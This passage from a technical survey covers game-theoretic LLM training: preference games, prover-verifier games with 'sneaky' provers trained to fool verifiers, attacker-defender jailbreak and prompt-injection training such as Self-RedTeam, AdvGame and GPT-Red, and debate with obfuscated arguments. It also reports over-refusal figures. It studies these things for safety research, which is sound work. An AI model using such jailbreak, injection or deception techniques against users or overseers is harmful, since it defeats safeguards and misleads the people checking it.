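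In a larger run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. The leader did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, scoring 71.7% to the follower's 61.9%.

### Several criteria at once

A judge may compare responses on several criteria, each with its own cycles. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues propose training for the criterion on which the model does worst. The minimax theorem then fails, as David Blackwell observed in 1956.

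For example, suppose response A always wins on brevity and response B always wins on detail. If the learner gives A with probability $p$ and the opponent gives it with probability $q$, the lower of the learner's two win rates is

$$\frac{1 - |p - q|}{2}.$$

A learner that moves second copies the opponent and gets 50%, while one that moves first can guarantee only 25%, by mixing evenly. Self-play fails because copying the opponent is always the best reply, which makes every policy a best response to itself. Training would therefore stay wherever it began, even at a policy that always gives A and guarantees nothing.

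Zhang and colleagues therefore make the learner commit first. One adversary chooses weights $w_k$ on the criteria, and another chooses a rival policy $\pi'$:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \min_{\pi'} \; \sum_k w_k P^k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $P^k$ is the win rate on criterion $k$. Three steps turn this three-player game into a regression for one learner:

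1. Solve for the rival. Its best reply is $\pi'(y') \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{-\sum_k w_k P^k(\pi \succ y')/\beta}$, which is the reference policy shifted towards responses that beat the learner. Substituting it gives $-\beta \log Z(w, \pi)$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the rival's probabilities sum to one.
2. Solve for the weights. This expression is concave in $w$, and a concave function over a set of weightings reaches its minimum at a corner, where one criterion has all the weight. The weights therefore reduce to a minimum over criteria, which the algorithm takes separately for each prompt.
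3. Train the policy by regression. The gradient for a response $z$ is its win rate on the worst criterion against the rival's best reply. The algorithm estimates it from reference responses, giving more weight to those that beat the current policy. It then fits changes in log-probability to these win rates with a squared loss, much as SPPO does.

What remains is

$$\max_\pi \min_k \; -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{-P^k(\pi \succ y')/\beta}\big].$$

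With one criterion, this is the Nash learning objective after eliminating the opponent and dropping the learner's own KL penalty. In the example with brevity and detail, if the reference policy mixes the two evenly, the objective equals $\frac{1}{2}\min(p, 1-p)$ plus a constant, so the even mixture is optimal for every $\beta$. The opponent contributes only the constant because neither criterion is cyclic, so the minimum over criteria alone determines the optimal policy. If the two criteria were averaged instead, every policy would tie at 50%.

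Zhang and colleagues call the algorithm PROSPER. They prove that at least one of the policies from its $T$ rounds falls short of the best achievable value by at most roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus an error that depends on how well the regression fits. Their experiments remove each adversary in turn. One version replaces the rival with the fixed reference policy, and another has the judge give one verdict on the whole checklist. RLCF, an existing method, combines the checklist scores with fixed weights.

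| | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted. The adaptive rival added between 0.9 and 4.0 points, and its 1.6-point gain on Arena-Hard at 7B is within sampling error for 500 queries. Separate criteria added 13.5 points on AlpacaEval at 3B but made no clear difference at 7B. The comparison favours PROSPER because the researchers used Arena-Hard scores to choose how many training pairs to keep, and because their rerun of RLCF scored 17.2 on AlpacaEval at 7B, while the released RLCF model scores 28.1.

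PROSPER is the clearest case of a player that has been eliminated but still changes the objective. It trains no second model, but removing the rival from the game would turn the soft worst case into a win rate against the reference policy, and removing the choice of criterion would remove the minimum over criteria.

### Provers and verifiers

The minimax theorem also doesn't apply when the players' interests partly coincide. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between a verifier who wants the right answer to a yes-or-no question and a more capable prover who always argues for "yes". The two players cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

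One test problem shows why order matters. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the prover sees it. The prover's goal is a "yes" from the verifier, and it can send only a truthful message or a blank one. If the verifier commits first to saying "yes" only after the message "1", the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and every verdict is right. If the prover commits first, it does best by always sending a blank, because the verifier then has to guess with a 50% chance of being right, whereas an informative message would let it reject every 0.

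Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the particular question:

- If the verifier knows the question before choosing its strategy, it can simply settle on the right answer and ignore the prover, so it learns no method of checking.
- If the prover commits first, it has an incentive to send nothing useful.
- If both choose at once and see the question afterwards, reliable checking is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.
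- If the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards, every equilibrium is a reliable method of checking, and every reliable method is an equilibrium.

A verifier is reliable here if some prover can convince it of every true "yes" and no prover can convince it of a false one. The adversarial incentive also mattered in the simulations. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, while those trained in the game resisted deception even when the researchers froze them and optimised messages directly against them.

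Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied these games to language models solving school mathematics problems. One model from the GPT-4 family played both a helpful prover and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then trained the provers against it.

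Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Training for correct answers alone gave the highest accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost to make solutions easier to check a legibility tax.

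The sneaky prover changes the verifier's training data by supplying wrong solutions that are hard to spot, and the verifier changes the helpful prover's reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a reliable verifier exists exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and anticipates the provers' best replies. Training follows this order only loosely, because the verifier is trained only against earlier provers. The method also needs problems with known answers.

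*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) later extended the game to several provers and verifiers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes training a model to convince a hand-written verifier that stays fixed, so the model is the only learner.

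### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), argue that training against one opponent is too narrow, and extend Nash learning to $n$ players. They define a player's payoff as the probability that its response beats the others' responses as a group. But their update rule uses the average of pairwise win rates, which corresponds to the payoff

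$$u_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If all the other players use the same policy $\pi^*$, every term in the sum is $P(\pi_i \succ \pi^*)$, so the average is too:

$$u_i = P(\pi_i \succ \pi^*) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The symmetric equilibria are the same for any $n$, because $\pi^*$ is a best reply in this game exactly when it is one in the two-player game. The update likewise reduces to SPPO's when all players are copies of the current model.

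In practice, MNPO's opponents are earlier versions of the model. The judge compares two responses from the current model, and the earlier versions affect the loss only through the log-probabilities they assign to those responses. A weighted sum of these log-probabilities equals the log-probability under a single blended policy, apart from a constant that cancels when the loss compares the two responses. One learner with that blended policy as its reference would therefore have the same loss. The MNPO paper's way of counting players would also make DPO a two-player game, with the starting model as the opponent.

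MNPO scored 54.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with two players, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. The number of players doesn't change the symmetric equilibrium, so the gain must come from the anchors, the path of training or the tuning, which included a search over six weights for each of two earlier models. MNPO led INPO by 1.0 point with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator and by 4.8 points with an older GPT-4 model. A reward model judged responses during training, so preference cycles can't explain the gains.

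The argument about averages assumes that all players share one reward model. Wu and colleagues also gave each player a different reward model, so the players were no longer symmetric and convergence was no longer guaranteed. Going from two players to three raised scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but the third player also added a third reward model. Training one learner on all three reward models would show whether the game itself helped. In another variant, the opponents are outside language models. Wu and colleagues show that the loss for this variant corresponds to training one learner to maximise reward while staying close to several teachers.

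*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) uses a different payoff. It studies a model that offers $k$ responses to a user, who picks one. In the corresponding game with $k+1$ players, each player writes one response and wins only if the user prefers it to all $k$ others together. This payoff can't be broken down into pairwise win rates.

Suppose 60% of users prefer A, 40% prefer B, and users choose at random between identical responses. The two-player Nash policy always gives A, as does the equilibrium of the game with averaged payoffs. Offering more samples from that policy never helps the 40%, so it wins only 60% of the time against an opponent that gives B. In Cai and Zheng's game with three players, always giving A isn't an equilibrium, because a player who switched to B would win all the B supporters. If the other two players give A with probability $p$, the payoffs are

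$$u(A) = 0.6 - 0.6p + \frac{p^2}{3}, \qquad u(B) = 0.4p + \frac{(1-p)^2}{3}.$$

These are equal at $p = 0.8$, where both are $1/3$. Two samples from this policy therefore win two thirds of the time against any single response. For $k = 3$, the equilibrium policy gives A about 68% of the time, and as $k$ grows, that frequency approaches 60%, the share of users who prefer A.

Any opponent loses to $k$ samples from the equilibrium policy with probability at least $k/(k+1)$. This is because, if all $k+1$ players use that policy, each wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$ by symmetry, and no player can do better by deviating. No method can guarantee a higher probability in general. With the Nash policy, by contrast, the win rate can stay arbitrarily close to one half for some populations, however many samples the user sees.

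Even here, the extra players aren't essential, because Cai and Zheng show that a two-player zero-sum game leads to the same guarantee. In that game, a model draws $k$ samples from its policy and an opponent draws one. The two players' gradients mirror each other when their policies are equal, so training has to maintain only one policy. The target changes because the user picks the best of several responses, and a developer could write down that payoff without imagining $k+1$ players.

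A policy trained for several samples has a weaker guarantee when the user sees only one, $1/(k+1)$ instead of one half. The results also assume that the user, or a program acting for them, reliably picks the best response. Cai and Zheng haven't yet tested the method on language models.

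## Training attackers and defenders together

In attacker-defender training, one model writes prompts meant to draw out bad answers, and another learns to answer them well. Their objectives conflict, so the game looks more natural than one in which a model competes with a copy of itself. But the defender reads the prompt before it answers, and this order of moves limits what the attacker can change.

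### The game and its safety theorem

Developers usually make models safer in two separate stages. They collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and then train the model to handle them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, combine the two stages in a method called Self-RedTeam. A single model plays both roles, and one round goes as follows:

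1. The attacker receives a plain request, called a seed, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the request so that the defender is more likely to misjudge it, while keeping the intent.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
4. A classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for helping with harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite.

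Training includes harmless seeds because a defender given only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything. Both roles also receive some reward for using the right format, and the attacker receives some for preserving the seed's intent.

The theory uses a simpler version. Let $\rho$ be the attacker's policy, $\pi$ the defender's, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. The judge gives a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1, and the game is

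$$\min_\rho \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. They then prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely.

To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would leave the defender with a payoff of −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

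This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a model that refuses everything can be an equilibrium defender. Suppose there are only two prompts, one for which no response beats a refusal and one that has a helpful answer worth 1. If the attacker always sends the first prompt and the defender refuses both, neither can gain by changing strategy.

The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the defender answered the harmless prompt helpfully half the time and unsafely half the time. Its average score on that prompt would be 0, so the attacker would still have no reason to send it. This is also an equilibrium, even though half the defender's answers to that prompt are unsafe.

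Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. They still use it to argue that both players should be trained, because freezing either one would give up the theorem's guarantee.

### The best answer to a prompt

That argument fails for the training target. Against a given attacker, the defender maximises

$$\sum_x \rho(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

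Each prompt has its own term in the defender's objective, and a sufficiently flexible defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately. The attacker's policy appears only as the weight $\rho(x)$, which affects how much a prompt counts but not which answer to it is best. With a KL penalty, the solution is the usual RLHF policy, which doesn't depend on the attacker. Like the follower in Stackelberg learning, the defender sees the other player's move before responding.

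A defender with unlimited capacity, trained alone on a dataset that included every prompt, would therefore learn the best answer to each, which is more than the equilibrium requires. In the example with two prompts, such a defender would always answer the harmless prompt helpfully, because that prompt is in its data. The equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt, so the game barely constrains how the defender answers it.

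Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, note the same property in their own method, AdvGame, which trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. The defender's problem can be solved separately for each prompt, and it has a single solution that doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker's best policy is then its best reply to that solution. In theory, one could therefore solve the defender's problem first and the attacker's second, as two single-agent problems, without playing a game.

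The attacker controls the data the defender trains on. Nobody can train a model on every possible prompt, and Self-RedTeam starts from just 26,000 seeds. The defender learns little from prompts it already handles well, so an attacker that keeps finding prompts the defender gets wrong makes each training example more useful, even though the right answer to each prompt stays the same.

### Where this argument stops

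The argument assumes that the score depends only on the prompt and the answer. This is true in Self-RedTeam, where the classifier judges the rewritten prompt itself. In AdvGame, the judge also receives the seed the attacker started from and whether it was harmful. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to infer this from the prompt.

The attacker can then affect which answer is best. Suppose half the seeds are harmful, and the attacker turns 40% of the harmful seeds and 10% of the harmless ones into the same ambiguous prompt. That prompt comes from a harmful seed 80% of the time, so the defender should be cautious. If the attacker swapped the two rates, the figure would be 20%, and the defender should help.

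Limited capacity has a similar effect. For example, a defender might be able to learn to handle only one of two families of prompts, A and B, which make up 90% and 10% of the dataset. Trained alone, it learns family A and fails on 10% of the data. An attacker that adapts would send only family B and succeed every time. Against that attacker, the defender does best by choosing at random which family to handle, with equal probability, which limits its failure rate to 50%. Training a limited model against an adaptive attacker can therefore change the objective from average-case to worst-case performance.

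Real models show this kind of trade-off between safety and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). A model that can't reliably tell disguised harmful prompts from odd but harmless ones has to apply similar caution to both. How cautious it becomes depends on the mix of prompts the attacker sends.

The argument also fails when the attacker and defender share weights, because it assumes that the defender's policy can change without changing the attacker's. In Self-RedTeam, every update to the attacker also changes the defender, including on prompts that neither has seen. Paulus and colleagues avoid sharing weights because they think a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender. Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly to save computation. They also found it important to normalise each role's rewards separately, so that one set of weights could learn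 from opposite signals.

### Self-play against a static set of prompts

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on a static set of prompts. Some runs also included supervised training on the original model's own answers to harmless prompts, to preserve its conversational ability. The results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were:

| | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
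|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Static prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Static prompts, supervised data | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, supervised data | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The first three columns give the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) on three collections of jailbreaks. The harmless prompts come from a part of WildJailbreak whose prompts are designed to look harmful.

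With supervised data included, self-play beat static training on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak in all five models that Liu and colleagues trained. On DAN, however, it was slightly worse in four of the five. All five self-play models also answered fewer of the harmless prompts. The largest drop, from 89.4% to 80.6%, was in a Llama model whose safety training had been removed beforehand. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from greater caution in general. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, so it isn't a very independent test.

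Self-play used about 50% more training samples than static training, but this probably explains little of the gain. The extra samples appear to be the attacker's turns. The attacker rewrites half the prompts, which adds one attacker sample for every two defender samples, so the defender probably practised on no more prompts than the static defender did. The static defender also became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts early on, so more of the same prompts would probably have taught it little.

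A bigger problem is that the static defenders seem to have trained on plain requests and then been tested on disguised ones. Liu and colleagues describe the static training prompts as attacks, but their appendix indicates that only the runs with an active attacker included rewritten prompts. If so, the comparison shows that training on rewritten prompts helps, but not that the model rewriting them has to keep learning. Liu and colleagues also left the static defenders out of their tests against automated attackers that adapt to the finished model.

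They did study the reverse case, in which an attacker trains against a frozen defender. GPT-4o sorted the resulting attacks into 35 tactics, and 86.3% of the attacks used the same one. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender that keeps learning can evidently push an attacker to vary its methods, because a tactic stops working once the defender learns to handle it.

It is less clear that more varied attacks produce a safer defender. In one version of self-play, the model didn't reason privately before acting, and its attacks were the least varied of all. When this model was trained without supervised data, attacks from WildGuardTest succeeded against it 4.7% of the time, slightly less than the 5.4% for standard self-play. But it did worse on DAN, where attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for standard self-play.

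### What the attacker should be rewarded for

Adversarial training came from image classification, where tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. During training, an attacker searches for the most damaging small change to each image, and the classifier learns from the altered images. Researchers usually write this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises the loss that the classifier minimises.

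Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker and the classifier need different objectives. Training can't directly optimise whether a label is right or wrong, because the error jumps between zero and one. Developers instead use cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound is a sensible goal for the classifier, but raising it may not help the attacker, since the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

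Suppose a classifier chooses among ten labels. For one altered image, it gives the correct label a probability of 11%, one wrong label 9% and the other eight 10% each. It still classifies the image correctly, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. For a second altered image, it gives the correct label 49% and a wrong label 51%. It misclassifies this image, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image, even though it doesn't fool the classifier.

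Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the lead of the best-scoring wrong label over the correct one. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Under the usual method, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 46.7% and fell to 39.9% by the end of training. With the new objective, accuracy peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. The peaks were similar, so the main benefit was that accuracy fell much less later in training.

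Paulus and colleagues make a similar case for language models. If the attacker earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker instead earns reward when the defender confuses harmful and harmless requests, complying when the seed is harmful or refusing when it is harmless.

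This change to the attacker's reward replaces training prompts that merely confuse the defender with ones that exploit its misjudgements. The best answer to any given prompt stays the same, apart from the problem of hidden intent.

The reported ablations don't isolate the effect of this choice of reward. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses a similar training algorithm. With Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 22.3% for the AdvGame version. But the two also differ in whether the players share weights, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

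### Freezing the attacker

Paulus and colleagues did test the frozen attacker missing from Self-RedTeam. Their frozen attacker learned to write prompts in the required format but got no training in how to succeed. They also tried a judge that scored each answer on its own instead of comparing two side by side. In another run, the current models generated the training data, instead of versions whose weights are a running average over recent steps. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

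| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Answers scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

The first three columns again give attack success rates, and Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness. Training the attacker roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak, from 16.6% to 8.5%, with no real loss of helpfulness. But a frozen attacker was enough for most of the improvement over the original model, accounting for 99% of the reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN.

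The judge and the weight averaging mattered more than the attacker's training. The averaging stands in for the mixed opponent in Nash-MD, so it has a game-theoretic origin. But averaging weights can also stabilize the training of a single learner, and these results don't show that it helps for reasons specific to games.

A defence without an attacker model can match AdvGame on some tests. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with circuit breakers, a method that alters a model's internal representations of harmful content, on two closely related Llama models. Attacks on HarmBench succeeded 7.4% of the time against AdvGame and 7.3% against circuit breakers. On DAN, they succeeded 42% of the time against AdvGame and only 1% against circuit breakers. The AdvGame model was more useful, scoring 41.0 on Arena-Hard, against 22.1 for circuit breakers, and answering 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak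 prompts, against 48.4%. But the Llama model had answered 98.8% of those prompts before training, so AdvGame also caused substantial over-refusal.

Besides shortening the players' turns, *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested two other parts of its method, AdvGRPO. One trains the attacker alone first, and the other normalises each type of reward separately before combining them. Averaged over three random seeds, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the full method, 22.9% with the shorter turns, 30.4% without the separate normalisation and 32.1% without first training the attacker alone.

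These differences are uncertain. The variant without the head start had a standard deviation of 16.9 points across seeds, which is larger than its 10.3-point gap from the full method. The attacker kept learning in every variant, so the ablation can't show whether it needs to keep learning once it is strong.

The paper suggests that the attacker's strength matters. According to the paper, the defender dominates unless the attacker has a head start, because stopping weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. A defender that makes no mistakes has nothing to learn from. In line with this, training the defender against a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. The defender also answered fewer harmless prompts, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

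Comparisons between these papers are unreliable because they measure the same model differently. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B has an attack success rate of 18.8% on HarmBench in the AdvGRPO experiments and 31.6% in the AdvGame experiments. AdvGRPO also takes its figures for rival methods from Paulus and colleagues instead of retesting those methods.

### Many defenders

The AdvGRPO attacker settled on a narrow set of attacks even though its defender kept learning. This conflicts with the Self-RedTeam result and means that a learning opponent isn't enough to keep attacks varied. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's word choices more random didn't solve the problem. The paper suggests training against a pool of different defenders.

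OpenAI trained an attacker and a defender together in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a model's input that try to override what the developer or user asked for. It can test an attack on the defender several times before submitting a final version.

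The rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker earns reward for a valid attack that achieves its goal, and a checker rejects attacks that change things a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Rewarding task completion discourages over-refusal, because a defender that refused to do anything would gain little.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to find each one's particular weaknesses. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which indicates that the attacker had adapted to each defender. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety in attacks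 came from differences among them rather than from their learning.

Wallace and colleagues also compared three kinds of attacker in a smaller controlled experiment:

- a frozen language model that received only a prompt telling it to attack
- a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and refine them
- an attacker that trained alongside the defender

Wallace and colleagues then measured each defender's robustness to direct prompt injections on held-out tests. The defender whose attacker also trained improved fastest and ended up the most robust. They show this result in a graph but don't state the size of the gap in the text.

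This agrees with the AdvGame ablation that training the attacker helps. But the frozen attackers had never trained for the task, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a skilled attacker from the benefit of one that keeps adapting. Testing against an attacker trained in advance and then frozen would separate them.

Wallace and colleagues matched attackers from different points in training against defenders from different points. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender. This is some evidence that the players were not cycling as in rock-paper-scissors, because cycling would have made later attackers worse against some of the earlier defenders.

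OpenAI's use of GPT-Red in production is close to the missing experiment, but it lacks a control. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, then generated attacks that OpenAI added to the training data for the next model, GPT-5.6. For some of the tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held back the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best case.

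On one difficult category of direct prompt injection, robustness was 5.2% for GPT-5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, and OpenAI had been adding attacks from earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the attacks, or whether a static collection of equally strong attacks would have worked as well.

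## What opposed debaters add in theory

In attacker-defender training, the opponent changes which prompts the model practises on, whereas in debate it helps score the answer. If one debater exposes errors that the judge would have missed, false answers stop earning reward, and this changes the policy that training aims at.

### One expert or two

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. After training, a developer can ask for the answer without running the debate.

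"AI safety via debate" bases its case for a second agent on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The paper replaces the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that such a program can check. For example, an expert can show that a number has a divisor in a given range by naming the divisor, and the judge only has to divide. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. A typical PSPACE problem is working out who wins a game like Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves.

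With one expert, the judge can settle questions of the first form below. With two opposed experts, it can settle questions of the second form:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) = 1, \qquad\qquad \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

With a single expert, the condition is that some argument $x$ convinces the judge about question $q$. With two opposed experts, the condition is that the first has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, there is an answer $x_2$, and so on, after which the judge is convinced. The judge could never go through every possible reply, but an optimal opponent will pick the most damaging one, and if that reply fails, all the others would have failed too. Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

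### A small debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test one number at a time, but has no time to test all of them. One debater, Alice, claims there are 7. In each round she has to split her total between two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half to examine next:

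| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge confirms that each split adds up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but because her total is wrong, at least one half would still be wrong in every round. If she had claimed 6, she could have answered truthfully throughout, and Bob would have had no error to challenge.

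The debate reached the error because Bob chose the false half each time. If a coin had picked the half, the debate would have ended at 15 only once in 16 attempts, and Alice would have won the rest. With $2^{100}$ numbers instead of 16, random choices would lead to a single error once in $2^{100}$ attempts, while a Bob who always recognises the false half would find it in 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier, had to name the digit after seeing only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was an early demonstration that the game could be played. A single honest helper could also have picked out informative pixels, so we can't attribute the gain to the opposition alone. The agents also couldn't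 lie about a pixel, whereas debaters who use language can lie about almost anything.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They say the usefulness of debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may hold for some questions and fail for others.

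The judge must also be right about whichever small claim the debate ends on. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose a judge's only mistake about these numbers is believing that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. A dishonest Alice can then claim there are 26 and win, because her only error is the one the judge shares. An honest Alice who claims there are 25 can lose, because Bob can steer the debate to 91.

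A judge's random errors do less damage in a debate, because the judge decides only one small claim. Without an opponent to narrow the dispute, a person may have to make many checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a review that rejects a claim if any check fails. If a person gets each check right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim that has to pass 20 checks may survive only 36% of the time.

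Finally, the argument has to break down into steps the judge can check, and the debaters have to be able to tell which step is wrong. This last condition turned out to be the hardest to meet.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, which is believed to be infeasible at this size. He has to guess, and if he guesses wrong, Alice wins.

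This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so misleading the judge takes her almost no effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments had come up naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't limited to examples from cryptography.

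One reply is to have Alice write out her whole argument in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits both debaters to a realistic amount of computation. The honest debater shouldn't need much more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the computation is. For a legal contract, people would judge a small number of sentences, no matter how long the contract is.

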